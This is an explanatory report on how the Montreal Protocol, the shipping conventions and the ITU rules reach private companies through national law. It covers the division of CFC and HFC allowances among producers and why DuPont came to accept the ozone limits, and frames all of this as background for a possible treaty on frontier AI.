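# How Treaties on Ozone, Shipping and Telecommunications Bind Private Companies, and What Would Carry Over to Frontier AI

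## How a treaty between states reaches a private company

A treaty binds only the states that accept it, but in many industries companies do almost everything that a treaty is meant to control. Governments have dealt with this problem for decades in ozone-depleting chemicals, merchant shipping and telecommunications, where companies make the chemicals, own the ships and operate the satellites. Any treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) would face the same problem, because companies build most of those models.

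The Montreal Protocol limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once the standard fluids in refrigerators and spray cans. It followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, which called for joint research and data exchange but required no cuts, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), a record of ozone negotiations by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD). Governments adopted the Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in 1989. Its 198 parties (states that have agreed to be bound by it) include every member of the United Nations.

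The two main shipping conventions are SOLAS, on the safety of life at sea, and MARPOL, on pollution from ships. SOLAS dates from 1914, two years after the Titanic sank, and its present version from 1974. MARPOL dates from 1973, and Rodríguez Luna and Martinez Marín (2024), in *Climate Governance*, connect its adoption with the oil spills of the period, which averaged 79 a year in the 1970s. It did not take effect until 1983, after a further protocol. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency with 176 member states, administers both conventions, and ships registered in the states that are parties to them make up nearly all of the world's merchant tonnage.

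The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the oldest of the three regimes. Twenty European states founded it in 1865 to connect their telegraph lines, and it is now a UN agency with 194 member states. Its Radio Regulations, which are a treaty, divide the radio spectrum among different uses and set out how a state obtains protected use of frequencies and satellite orbits.

### From ratification to a fine

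A treaty binds nobody when negotiators adopt its text. Each state must then consent to it, usually by ratification, a formal act that makes the state a party. This can take years. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which adds a group of newer refrigerants to the controls. In November 2024 the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Protocol, counted 163 ratifications, with 35 parties yet to ratify. The number of ratifications can mislead, though, and tonnage is a better measure if the aim is to reach shipowners. Rodríguez Luna and Martinez Marín report that 105 states had ratified the 1997 protocol that added air pollution to MARPOL. These states were about 60% of the parties to the original convention but accounted for 96.7% of the world's tonnage.

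A state that has ratified a treaty imposes the treaty's requirements on companies through an implementing law, which is a national statute or regulation. In the United Kingdom, a ratified treaty has no force in the courts until Parliament legislates. In the Netherlands, some treaty rules enter national law directly, but someone still has to define the offence, set the penalty and put an agency in charge. The implementing law normally requires a company to have permission for the regulated activity (a licence, a quota or a certificate), and a company that operates without permission or breaks its terms faces a fine, seizure or prosecution. If a government ratifies a treaty but never legislates, a company that acts contrary to the treaty may well be breaking no law.

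One of the fullest judicial accounts of how a treaty reaches a private company comes from deep-sea mining. A company may mine the seabed beyond national waters only if a state sponsors it. Nauru proposed to sponsor Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., and Tonga proposed to sponsor Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. In March 2010, according to a commentary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Nauru asked for a legal opinion on how much a sponsoring state might have to pay if things went wrong. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011). It explained that the treaty obliges states to exercise their power over the companies that have their nationality and are under their control, and that domestic law then gives the treaty's rules their effect on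 those companies.

### What entitles a state to regulate a firm

Jurisdiction is a state's authority to regulate, and lawyers separate the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. Ryngaert and Ringbom (2016), in their introduction to a journal issue on the powers of port states, point out that a state can enforce only what it had the authority to prescribe. So a state needs some link to a firm to regulate it, and four links matter here.

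Territory is the simplest basis for regulating a company. A state may regulate a factory on its soil regardless of who owns it, and on the usual view it may also regulate an act that takes place only partly on its soil. Nationality lets a state regulate its own people and the companies incorporated under its law, even when they work abroad. The seabed rules also cover firms that a state's nationals effectively control, so a subsidiary with a foreign parent may fall under two governments.

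A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, known as its flag state. On the high seas, with few exceptions, only the flag state has jurisdiction over the ship. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires the flag state to exercise control over its ships and have qualified people inspect them.

The remaining way for a treaty to reach a company is through conditions on entry to a port or a market. Ports are part of a state's territory, and foreign merchant ships have no general right to enter them. The usual argument is that a state that may refuse a ship altogether may also admit it on conditions. Those conditions can cover things done far away, such as how a foreign yard built the hull. Even where a port state may lack authority over oil dumped in mid-ocean, it can prosecute the crew for presenting a false oil record book in port. Ryngaert and Ringbom note that such cases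 have met surprisingly little protest, and they wonder whether territory is still a useful way to divide authority between states when it is applied this broadly. They also find it paradoxical that turning a ship away is legally easier to justify than fining it, since exclusion usually costs the owner more, especially when several states act together.

States can also use port entry to hold ships to a treaty that their flag states never joined. Under MARPOL's rule of "no more favourable treatment", parties apply the treaty's standards to such ships in their ports. This probably does not breach the principle that a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, since the flag state itself owes nothing new and the ship becomes subject to the port's terms by choosing to come. Ryngaert and Ringbom expect the strongest limits on this power to come from world trade law, under which a state may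 have to show that a restriction serves a legitimate public purpose and does not merely protect its own industry. The same limits apply when a state sets conditions on goods entering its market.

A firm can escape some of these links more easily than others. An owner can move a ship to another register in days. Moving a headquarters is harder, and a firm cannot move its customers.

### A number to meet, or an effort to make

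What a treaty requires a state to do with its authority over a firm depends on whether the obligation is one of result or one of conduct, which is usually judged by a standard of "due diligence". The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, set out the distinction in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. A state breaches an obligation of result if it fails to bring about the required result. It breaches an obligation of conduct if it fails to use all the means at its disposal, but not if it used them and still missed the aim.

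The Montreal Protocol's limits have the form of an obligation of result. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000), an official edition of the text, defines a country's consumption of a controlled chemical as

consumption = production + imports − exports,

and the Protocol then weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential (the ozone damage done by a tonne of it relative to a tonne of CFC-11). From 1994 a developed country's consumption of the main CFCs could not exceed 25% of its 1986 level, and from 1996 it could not exceed zero, apart from uses that the parties agree are essential. A country that scored 100 in 1986 therefore had to score 25 or less in 1994. It could close one plant, shrink them all or tax the product, and it was free to go further than the Protocol required. At 26 it was in breach, however hard its officials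 had tried.

Under these clauses, each party "shall ensure" that its national level stays under the limit. The seabed treaty uses the same verb, giving sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors follow the rules, but ITLOS read it there as an obligation of conduct. The Chamber relied partly on the French and Spanish texts, whose verbs (*veiller à*, *velar*) suggest watching over something. A government that exceeded its CFC limit seems unlikely to succeed if it relies on that reading, because a sponsoring state has to ensure another person's good behaviour, while a party to the Protocol has to ensure a figure for the whole country. Still, the International Court of Justice warned that the line between obligations of conduct and obligations of result is not always sharp and that each provision has to be interpreted separately. It also rejected the idea that one type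 is always the heavier burden.

According to the International Court, due diligence requires a state to have legislation, administrative procedures and a means of enforcement. The rules must cover private as well as public operators, and the state must monitor whether the rules work. ITLOS held that measures that are sufficient now may become insufficient in light of new scientific or technical knowledge, and that riskier activities require stricter care.

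It is less settled how far, if at all, poor or small states are held to a lower standard. Poisel, in *Deep Seabed Mining*, reads the 2011 opinion as setting the highest standard for every sponsoring state, rich or poor. The International Court, writing about climate, treated a state's capabilities as a key factor in what diligence requires, but said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption. If the standard is lower for states with less capacity, a company has a reason to settle where the government can do least.

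Suppose a factory secretly makes 500 tonnes of CFCs. Under a national limit, those tonnes count towards the country's total, and the state may be in breach even if its inspectors were competent and the factory hid its production well. Under due diligence, the question is how often the inspectors came, what they checked, and what the government did once it knew. A numerical limit is much easier to judge, but it needs something that governments can count and add up across a country, such as tonnes of a chemical. The seaworthiness of a fleet can't be added up this way, and the flag state's general duty to control its ships looks much closer to due diligence.

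### Whose breach it is

None of this makes the factory's act an act of the state. In international law a state is responsible for its own organs, such as its ministries, police and courts, but not normally for private persons unless, for instance, they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Some governments in the climate case argued that they therefore bore no responsibility for emissions by private companies. The International Court replied that this argument missed the point because states have a duty to regulate private actors, and a state can breach that duty without the company's emissions being treated as its own. A government that never passed the necessary laws can be in breach for that omission alone, whether or not damage results. Damage matters only when another state claims reparation.

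ITLOS explained that treaties so often take this middle course because it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by every person under its jurisdiction, but unsatisfactory to let the state avoid responsibility by blaming the company. The seabed treaty therefore does not hold a sponsoring state liable for damage its contractor causes if the state has adopted laws and administrative measures "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance.

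Both opinions are advisory, so neither binds a state as a judgment would. Both concern environmental harm, but their account of private conduct rests on general rules of state responsibility that apply well beyond the environment. Treaties can also depart from those rules, though states seldom accept as much responsibility as they do under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. That treaty makes a state internationally responsible for its national activities in space even when a private company carries them out, and it requires the state to authorise and continually supervise the company.

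### Three firms

The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol in 1988, and Congress wrote a phase-out of CFCs into the Clean Air Act in 1990. In the 1990s, the Environmental Protection Agency gave each American CFC producer, such as DuPont, yearly allowances, and its rules treated every kilogram made without one as a separate violation. The agency enforced these limits on DuPont, and the United States answered to the treaty's other parties for the national total.

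The Radio Regulations forbid a private company to run a transmitter without a government licence. A satellite operator also needs its government to file its system with the ITU, because only an administration, the department or agency responsible for a state's ITU obligations, can do so. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies put four small satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused it permission. That December the company paid a $900,000 penalty to the Commission rather than to the ITU, which has no power to fine companies.

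When a Greek company registers a tanker in Liberia, Liberia becomes the flag state, and its law makes compliance with SOLAS and MARPOL a condition of keeping the ship in service. Surveyors, usually from a private classification society acting for Liberia, examine the ship before it first sails and then in a cycle of up to five years. The owner needs the resulting certificates to trade. When the tanker calls at Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors can check it and detain it if they find it unsafe. They can do this because the ship is in a Dutch port, even though the Netherlands has no tie to the owner or the flag.

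### A treaty that makes the firm pay

If the same tanker spills its cargo, a rarer kind of treaty applies. Governments negotiated the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage in 1969, two years after the tanker Torrey Canyon broke up off Cornwall, and most maritime states now apply a 1992 version. The convention itself places liability on the ship's registered owner. Victims need not show that the owner was careless or that Liberia supervised the ship badly. The owner escapes liability only in a few cases, such as an act of war or damage that a third party caused wholly and on purpose. Fishermen and hotel keepers can sue in the courts of the country where the damage occurred, without waiting for their government to bring a claim against another state. Courts in other states that have joined the convention must generally recognise the judgment.

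In return, the convention caps owners' liability according to the size of the ship. An owner loses the cap only by personally causing the damage, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result. A ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and victims may claim against the insurer directly. The seabed treaty has a similar but simpler arrangement. As ITLOS noted, one of its articles provides for the liability of the contractor and the international seabed authority, but not of the sponsoring state.

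Even this convention reaches companies through states. National courts hear the claims, and each member state must keep uninsured tankers from trading under its flag or using its ports. The United States never joined the convention and applies its own Oil Pollution Act of 1990 instead, so a Texas fisherman has to sue under American law if a spill ruins his catch.

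## National limits on CFC production and how they were divided among producers

The Montreal Protocol sets one limit on a country's production and another on its consumption, and leaves each government to divide them among its companies. Each limit is a percentage of the country's level in a past year or years, called the baseline. For CFCs in developed countries, the baseline year is 1986, the last full year before governments adopted the treaty.

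### How a country works out its level

HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's printing of the original 1987 text, defines production as the amount a country makes minus the amount it destroys by approved methods. The country multiplies each tonnage by the chemical's ODP and adds up the results:

production level = sum of (tonnes made − tonnes destroyed) × ODP

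To get its consumption level, the country adds its imports to its production and subtracts its exports, using the same weights. It does these sums separately for each group of chemicals. The five original CFCs, with ODPs from 0.6 to 1.0, make up one group. Three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers and have ODPs from 3 to 10, make up another. A country can offset an increase in one CFC by cutting another, but cutting CFCs doesn't raise its limit on halons.

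Suppose that in 1986 a country made 100,000 tonnes of CFC-12 (ODP 1.0) and 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113 (ODP 0.8), imported 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 (ODP 1.0) and exported 20,000 tonnes of CFC-12. Its levels were

production = (100,000 × 1.0) + (50,000 × 0.8) = 140,000

consumption = 140,000 + 5,000 − 20,000 = 125,000.

A 50% cut leaves the country with a production limit of 70,000 and a consumption limit of 62,500. It could halve every item, give up CFC-113 and make 70,000 tonnes of CFC-12, or keep all 50,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 40,000, and make only 30,000 tonnes of CFC-12. Each option uses the full production limit, so the country must export at least 7,500 more than it imports to stay within the consumption limit.

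The production limit stops a country from making unlimited CFCs for export, and the consumption limit stops it from replacing its own production with unlimited imports. Countries that make no CFCs only have to meet the consumption limit.

### The schedule for CFCs

The parties tightened the CFC limits twice in five years. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the schedule they agreed in London, which provided for a 1992 review aimed at speeding up the reductions. That review led to the schedule they adopted in Copenhagen, which remains in the consolidated treaty text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

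| Version | Limit for developed countries, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 100% from July 1989, 80% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 100% from July 1989, 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% from July 1989, 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The production limits were a little looser than those in the table. Under the 1987 text, a producing country at the 50% stage could make an extra amount, up to 15% of its 1986 level, to supply developing countries or to replace output from another party's plant. In the example above, that would raise the production limit from 70,000 to 91,000. After the 1996 phase-out, factories in developed countries could still legally make CFCs for the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries, in amounts that fell in steps to zero in 2010.

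### From the national figure to the company

Only five companies made CFCs in the United States in the late 1980s. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that divided the national limits among these companies and the importers, in proportion to what each had made or imported in 1986. The EPA had considered auctioning the right to produce, but gave it away for free. Every company's yearly allowances fell as the treaty lowered the national limits.

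A company needed both a production allowance and a consumption allowance for each kilogram of CFCs it produced, but only a consumption allowance for each kilogram it imported. A company that exported CFCs could reclaim consumption allowances. These rules apply the treaty's formula for consumption, production plus imports minus exports, to individual companies, so if every company stays within its allowances, the national total should stay within the limit.

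Companies could trade allowances, so a firm that could close a plant cheaply might sell its allowances to one that could not. A firm could also switch an allowance from one CFC to another according to their ozone-depletion potential (ODP). The Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 then required trades to reduce total output, which EPA did by cancelling a small share, generally 1%, of the allowances traded.

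When a cap makes a product scarce, its price rises, and a producer that received its allowances for free earns more on each tonne. Congress took back part of this gain with a tax that started in January 1990. Rooper (2024), in *An International Climate Success Story*, notes that excise taxes covered the first two rounds of chemicals under the Protocol. The opening rate was $1.37 per pound multiplied by the chemical's ozone depletion potential (ODP), so the tax was $1.37 on a pound of CFC-12 and about $1.10 on a pound of CFC-113. By 1995 the base rate was $5.35. American output was below the permitted total for part of this period, which suggests that the tax, or the search for substitutes, caused at least some of the reduction that people usually credit to the allowances.

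European Community regulations capped each producer's output based on what it had made in 1986, and the European Commission issued quotas to importers. The Community did not divide its limits through an allowance market like the American one. Later regulations also capped what a producer could sell inside the Community. The treaty let member states meet their consumption limits jointly, so a French plant could supply a German customer without changing the Community's total consumption. The Community also ended most CFC production a year before the treaty required it.

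### Transfers between countries

A party may also transfer part of its production limit to another party. The 1987 text called this "industrial rationalization" and allowed it only if at least one of the two had produced less than 25,000 ODP-weighted tonnes in 1986. The current text allows transfers between any two parties, as long as their combined production stays within their combined limits and both notify the treaty's secretariat.

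If two countries may each make 10,000 tonnes and each has a plant running at half capacity, one can close its plant and transfer its 10,000 tonnes to the other, which can then make 20,000 at a lower cost per tonne. The first country can buy what it needs from the second, but those purchases count towards its own consumption. Parties cannot trade their CFC consumption limits, although the treaty allows such trades in narrow circumstances for HCFCs, the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs.

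### More time for developing countries

A developing country qualifies for a ten-year delay if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person, and it may not exceed that figure during the delay. For a country of 50 million people, the ceiling is 15,000 tonnes, again weighted by ODP.

Its baseline also differs from that of a rich country. It is the country's average for 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that is lower. If the country of 50 million averaged 8,000 tonnes in those years, its cuts start from 8,000 tonnes. This was fairer than a 1986 baseline to countries that had barely begun to buy refrigerators, but its obvious weakness was that heavier use in the mid-1990s would raise a country's later limit.

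The ten-year delay for developing countries runs from the London schedule rather than the faster Copenhagen one, so they had to reach zero in 2010 rather than 2006. HCFCs have a separate timetable. Developing countries may consume up to 32.5% of their 2009–2010 average from 2025 and must stop in 2030, except for a small allowance for servicing old equipment. Developed countries reached that stage in 2020. The treaty also states that developing countries' capacity to meet their limits will depend on financial help and technology from richer parties.

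### Uses outside the limit

Some uses continue after the limit reaches zero because the parties vote to permit them. The London text allowed this for halons where "no adequate alternatives are available", and the Copenhagen changes extended this essential-use exemption to CFCs. A government applies for a quantity, and the parties decide how much its country may make or import. The parties have held that a use must be necessary for health or safety, or critical to the working of society. The best-known case is the asthma inhaler, which used CFCs to propel the drug. Manufacturers needed years to develop and test replacements.

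Feedstock, a chemical that a factory uses up entirely in making another chemical, doesn't need a vote because it isn't counted in the production total. The parties added this exclusion to the 1987 definition of production in 1990. If a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of CFC-113 and turns 9,000 of them into a plastic, only 1,000 tonnes count. The reasoning is that a chemical that has been used up cannot reach the ozone layer. This depends on the factory using up the chemical rather than leaking or selling some of it, and an inspector has to look inside the plant to check.

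The treaty's calculation also excludes the pesticide methyl bromide when exporters use it for quarantine or to treat goods before shipment, even though much of the gas, unlike feedstock, escapes into the air.

### The same design for HFCs in 2026

The Kigali Amendment applies these methods to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do no direct harm to the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so countries weight them by warming effect instead of ODP. For most developed countries, the baseline is average HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15% of the earlier HCFC baseline, with a matching formula for production. The formula presumably includes HCFCs because HFCs were about to replace them in their remaining uses.

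In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of December 2020 implements the treaty. Its limits follow the same steps: 60% of the baseline for 2024–2028, 30% from 2029, 20% from 2034 and 15% from 2036. EPA applies these percentages literally. ACHR News' *EPA Finalizes 2024-2028 HFC Allocation Rule* reports that EPA lowered the production baseline from 382,554,619 to 382,535,439 tonnes of "exchange value equivalent", the Act's warming-weighted unit, because companies had destroyed or transformed slightly more HFC in 2011–2013 than it had counted. The production limit that EPA (2025) announced for 2026 is 229,521,263, exactly 60% of the corrected baseline. The consumption limit for that year is 181,522,990.

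One allowance covers one tonne, weighted by the chemical's exchange value. The common car refrigerant HFC-134a has an exchange value of 1,430, so an importer needs 1,430 consumption allowances for each tonne, and a producer needs 1,430 production allowances as well as 1,430 consumption allowances. The air-conditioning refrigerant HFC-32 has a value of 675, so the same allowances cover more than twice the tonnage, which gives companies a reason to change chemicals before the limit requires it.

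Five companies share the general HFC production allowances for 2026. Solstice Advanced Materials, formerly part of Honeywell, has about 48% of the national total, while Iofina Chemical has 1,135 allowances. The general consumption allowances go to 74 companies, including Walmart, AutoZone and an offshore drilling firm that received 10.5. According to EPA's *HFC Allowances*, most shares are based on a company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, and some go to firms that entered the market in 2022.

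EPA first takes allowances for certain users out of the total. For 2026 these came to about 9.8 million, of which the military received 6.2 million. The rest were for inhalers, semiconductor plants, aircraft fire suppression, and a type of foam for boats and trailers. EPA held back another million in case inhaler makers had unforeseen needs. It later distributed set-aside allowances among the general holders, according to its *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026).

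The allowances expire at the end of the year and give the holder no property right. If a company breaks the rules, EPA can revoke its allowances and redistribute them to the other holders, so its rivals gain directly from the punishment.

Producers also still trade allowances. According to EPA's draft *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026), Solstice transferred away a net 8.4 million production allowances in 2025, and its competitor Chemours gained 5.1 million. Chemours used 84% as many production allowances as EPA had issued to it, and Solstice used 45%, though the usage figures for 2025 are preliminary. The programme still constrains producers despite the spare production allowances, because they also need consumption allowances, which are scarcer. American consumption has stayed much closer to its limit than production has.

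EPA issued the allowances for 2027 on 1 October 2026. By July it had not adopted rules for dividing the total from 2029, when the limit falls by half. Any method it picks will probably leave some firms feeling unfairly treated. *Petition for Review* (Williams, 2026) already asks a federal appeals court to review the 2026 allocation.

### Why governments cap makers and importers

The limits apply to production and imports rather than use mainly because CFCs had far fewer producers than users. Millions of garages, households and factories used CFCs, but a handful of companies in each producing country made them, in large plants with sales records, and imports came through customs. A regulator can check a few dozen sets of accounts far more easily than it can find every leaking refrigerator.

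With a cap on supply, the regulator also doesn't have to decide which uses should end first. As the chemical becomes scarce, its price rises, and the users who can switch most cheaply do so early. An aerosol company may change its propellant within a year, while a hospital with an expensive cooling system keeps buying the chemical at the higher price and switches later. To set limits for each use, officials would need to know the cost of switching in every industry, and the companies that have this information have reasons to exaggerate the cost.

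However, what a user can pay is a poor guide to social need, so governments add essential-use exemptions and reserved allowances. Congress also let EPA restrict HFCs directly in particular products. The agency must therefore judge individual uses again, and industries contest those judgements. EPA's *Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs)* lists a final rule that reconsiders some of the restrictions.

A supply cap gives less control over when the damage happens. The treaty counts a CFC when a factory makes it, but the gas may stay in a refrigerator or foam panel for decades before it escapes. Ending production did not recover the gas already in that equipment. Companies can also build up stocks before a cut and sell them afterwards.

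The formula for "consumption" leaves out chemicals inside manufactured products, so it doesn't exactly measure what a country's people use. The CFC in an imported refrigerator counts toward the consumption of the country that filled it. The American tax partly addressed this gap by applying to some imported products.

Output that nobody intends to sell is even harder to control with a limit on sales and supply. Plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas with little commercial use, and can vent it. The Kigali Amendment therefore separately requires parties to ensure that such plants destroy their HFC-23 emissions "to the extent practicable".

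Dividing a cap by past output also favours the companies that already dominate the market. A firm that cut production early may receive fewer allowances, although EPA's use of each company's three best years reduces this effect. A newcomer has to buy allowances from its competitors unless the government reserves some for new entrants.

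## Why CFC producers came to accept the limits

The companies that received these allowances had opposed limits on CFCs for more than a decade. The largest of them, DuPont, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. But CFCs made up only 2% of its revenue in 1987, according to Falkner (2005) in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

### From resistance to a phase-out

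In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. DuPont and other producers paid for research and asked governments to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. It also warned of the cost of acting too soon. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont estimated that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

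DuPont lost the argument over spray cans. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, said it would stop using CFC propellants. Other brands followed, and federal agencies then moved to end most aerosol uses. When EPA proposed in 1980 to regulate the remaining uses, DuPont helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. EPA never adopted the proposal. Newer studies had lowered the expected ozone loss to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in regulating CFCs further.

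DuPont had meanwhile looked for substitutes. Falkner reports that it spent some $70 million on them in the late 1970s, but in 1987 a company spokeswoman put the figure at $15 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. The two figures may cover different work. DuPont withdrew the funding in the early 1980s because the candidates were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

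In 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In September 1986 the Alliance accepted an international limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont announced its own change of policy just afterwards. DuPont supported a treaty to limit worldwide emissions but not to cut them, and maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. A year later governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC consumption, and the DuPont spokeswoman said the treaty did not need to require cutbacks.

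DuPont reversed its position on CFC cuts within three weeks in 1988. On 22 February three senators challenged the company to honour its old promise. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone had already declined over much of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont called for a total phase-out and said it would stop making CFCs, a business with sales of $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. It gave no date at first but later settled on the end of the century. The company spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, which Falkner describes as the largest research effort of its kind.

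### Profit from substitutes

By the 1980s CFCs were a poor business. The loss of the American aerosol market had left producers with too much capacity, and prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected to sell them at five to ten times the price of the main CFCs. Most buyers would barely notice the increase. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFC, paying five times as much for the refrigerant adds $8. But few customers would switch while cheap CFCs were still on sale, so the new market depended on government action. DuPont came close to saying this in 1986, when it complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided the "needed incentives" and estimated that with them, substitutes could be ready in about five years.

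This explains why DuPont revived its research in 1986, before there was a treaty. It doesn't show that the company already had a substitute ready, though European producers suspected so at the time. DuPont had known of promising chemicals since the late 1970s, but it still had to test them for toxicity and build the factories, and in September 1987 it estimated that production was five to seven years away. Jehn still writes, in a June 2026 blog post, that the producers changed their minds only after they had found substitutes. Profit also can't explain the timing of the 1988 reversal, since the economics of substitutes did not change in those three weeks.

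Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, argue that regulation works best when it gives tangible benefits to the companies it regulates. In cases they call "Stiglerian", after the economist George Stigler, the regulated firms lobby for the rules and gain from them, while the costs are spread thinly across many other people. In "Olsonian" cases, after the economist Mancur Olson, the benefits are spread thinly and the regulated firms have little reason to help. The limits on CFCs look Stiglerian from DuPont's side.

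Falkner disputes that the industry ever had a win-win solution. The producers lost an established market, and their customers had to pay for new designs. DuPont also expected to sell a replacement to the electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, but many of them switched to water-based cleaning or changed their process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Still, these losses are only weak evidence that profit didn't motivate DuPont, because it had to decide in 1986 based on what it expected to earn.

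### Fear of a stricter American law

American producers had already seen regulation by one country alone put them at a disadvantage. When the United States banned most CFC aerosols, European companies kept selling to the aerosol market, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market.

By 1986 they had reason to fear a repeat. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued EPA to make it regulate CFCs, and the settlement set a 1987 deadline for the agency to propose a decision. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up. Joseph Steed, DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs, and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. A treaty would also bind their European competitors, and its terms would probably be easier than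 those of domestic rules.

The dates fit this explanation well. DuPont's 1986 statement mentioned trade and "economic equity" and asked that any further American rules be consistent with international agreements. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reported that the Alliance praised EPA's proposed rule, which matched the treaty. There is less evidence that the companies feared a different kind of lawsuit, damages claims by people with skin cancer.

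Regulation by individual American states is also a weaker explanation for why producers accepted limits in 1986. Oregon had banned CFC aerosols in the 1970s, but the broader push by states came later. The Los Angeles Times (1990) counted at least 20 states that were considering rules on CFCs, and Vermont had already passed a ban on their use in car air conditioners that would apply after 1994.

### New scientific evidence

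DuPont credited the science for its decision to accept limits. In 1986 a company spokesman pointed to the ozone hole, according to the newsletter writer Montague, yet the company's written statement that September said that measurements showed no lasting change in the world's total ozone. The more important finding may have been an internal one by Steed and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont. In the summer of 1986 they calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, which supported the ceiling that DuPont then proposed.

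The scientific evidence best explains the timing of DuPont's 1988 announcement, which came nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. But the evidence did not force DuPont's decision. Falkner points out that the report did not settle the cause of the ozone loss or prescribe a policy, and most companies that used CFCs continued to defend the treaty's 50% cut as a reasonable compromise. Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's managers had effectively made the choice in 1986 and that the report only hastened it.

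### Customers and consumers

Consumer pressure clearly mattered in the 1970s, when it led to American producers losing the aerosol market. It explains less about DuPont's later decisions, because public interest in the United States had faded once spray cans stopped using CFCs, and food-packaging makers agreed to drop CFCs in April 1988, after DuPont's announcement.

Public pressure may have influenced Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer. Greenpeace campaigned against it from 1987, and CFCs made up only 0.5% of its turnover, so it had little reason to put up with bad publicity. But the campaign peaked in the summer of 1989, after Hoechst had promised to stop production by 1995.

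Unlike environmental groups, many industrial customers wanted CFCs to remain available, because they owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on them and DuPont's exit threatened their supplies. A user quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* hoped that governments would keep the treaty's required cut at 50%. DuPont later planned to stop production in 1994, but the American government asked it to continue for another year so that drivers could still get their air conditioners serviced.

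Fear of American regulation therefore seems the best explanation for DuPont's 1986 decision, and the new evidence seems the best explanation for the timing of its 1988 decision. Because DuPont had the prospect of selling substitutes, both decisions cost it much less than they would have cost a company with nothing else to sell.

It is harder to say whether governments or companies led the process. Benedick, who led the American negotiators, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* that governments acted before substitutes existed and that the treaty set companies racing to develop them. In the later *Contrasting Approaches* (1999), he calls people who dismiss the Protocol as an easy victory "revisionists". Falkner thinks Benedick's account leaves out half of the story, because companies' technical choices determined how far governments believed they could go. Benedick's account fits the 1987 treaty better,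 while Falkner's better fits the 1990 and 1992 revisions, which followed commitments by DuPont and Hoechst and the electronics industry's success in replacing CFC-113.

### What the engineers knew

Governments could not easily check an industry's claim that it had no alternative, as Edward Parson explains in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). Around 1980, the Rand Corporation and the US National Academy of Sciences each studied how far the United States could reduce its use of CFCs, relying largely on surveys and interviews with industry. Rand put the largest possible cut, at any price, at 25%, and the Academy put it at 50%. People who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical authority to dispute these figures.

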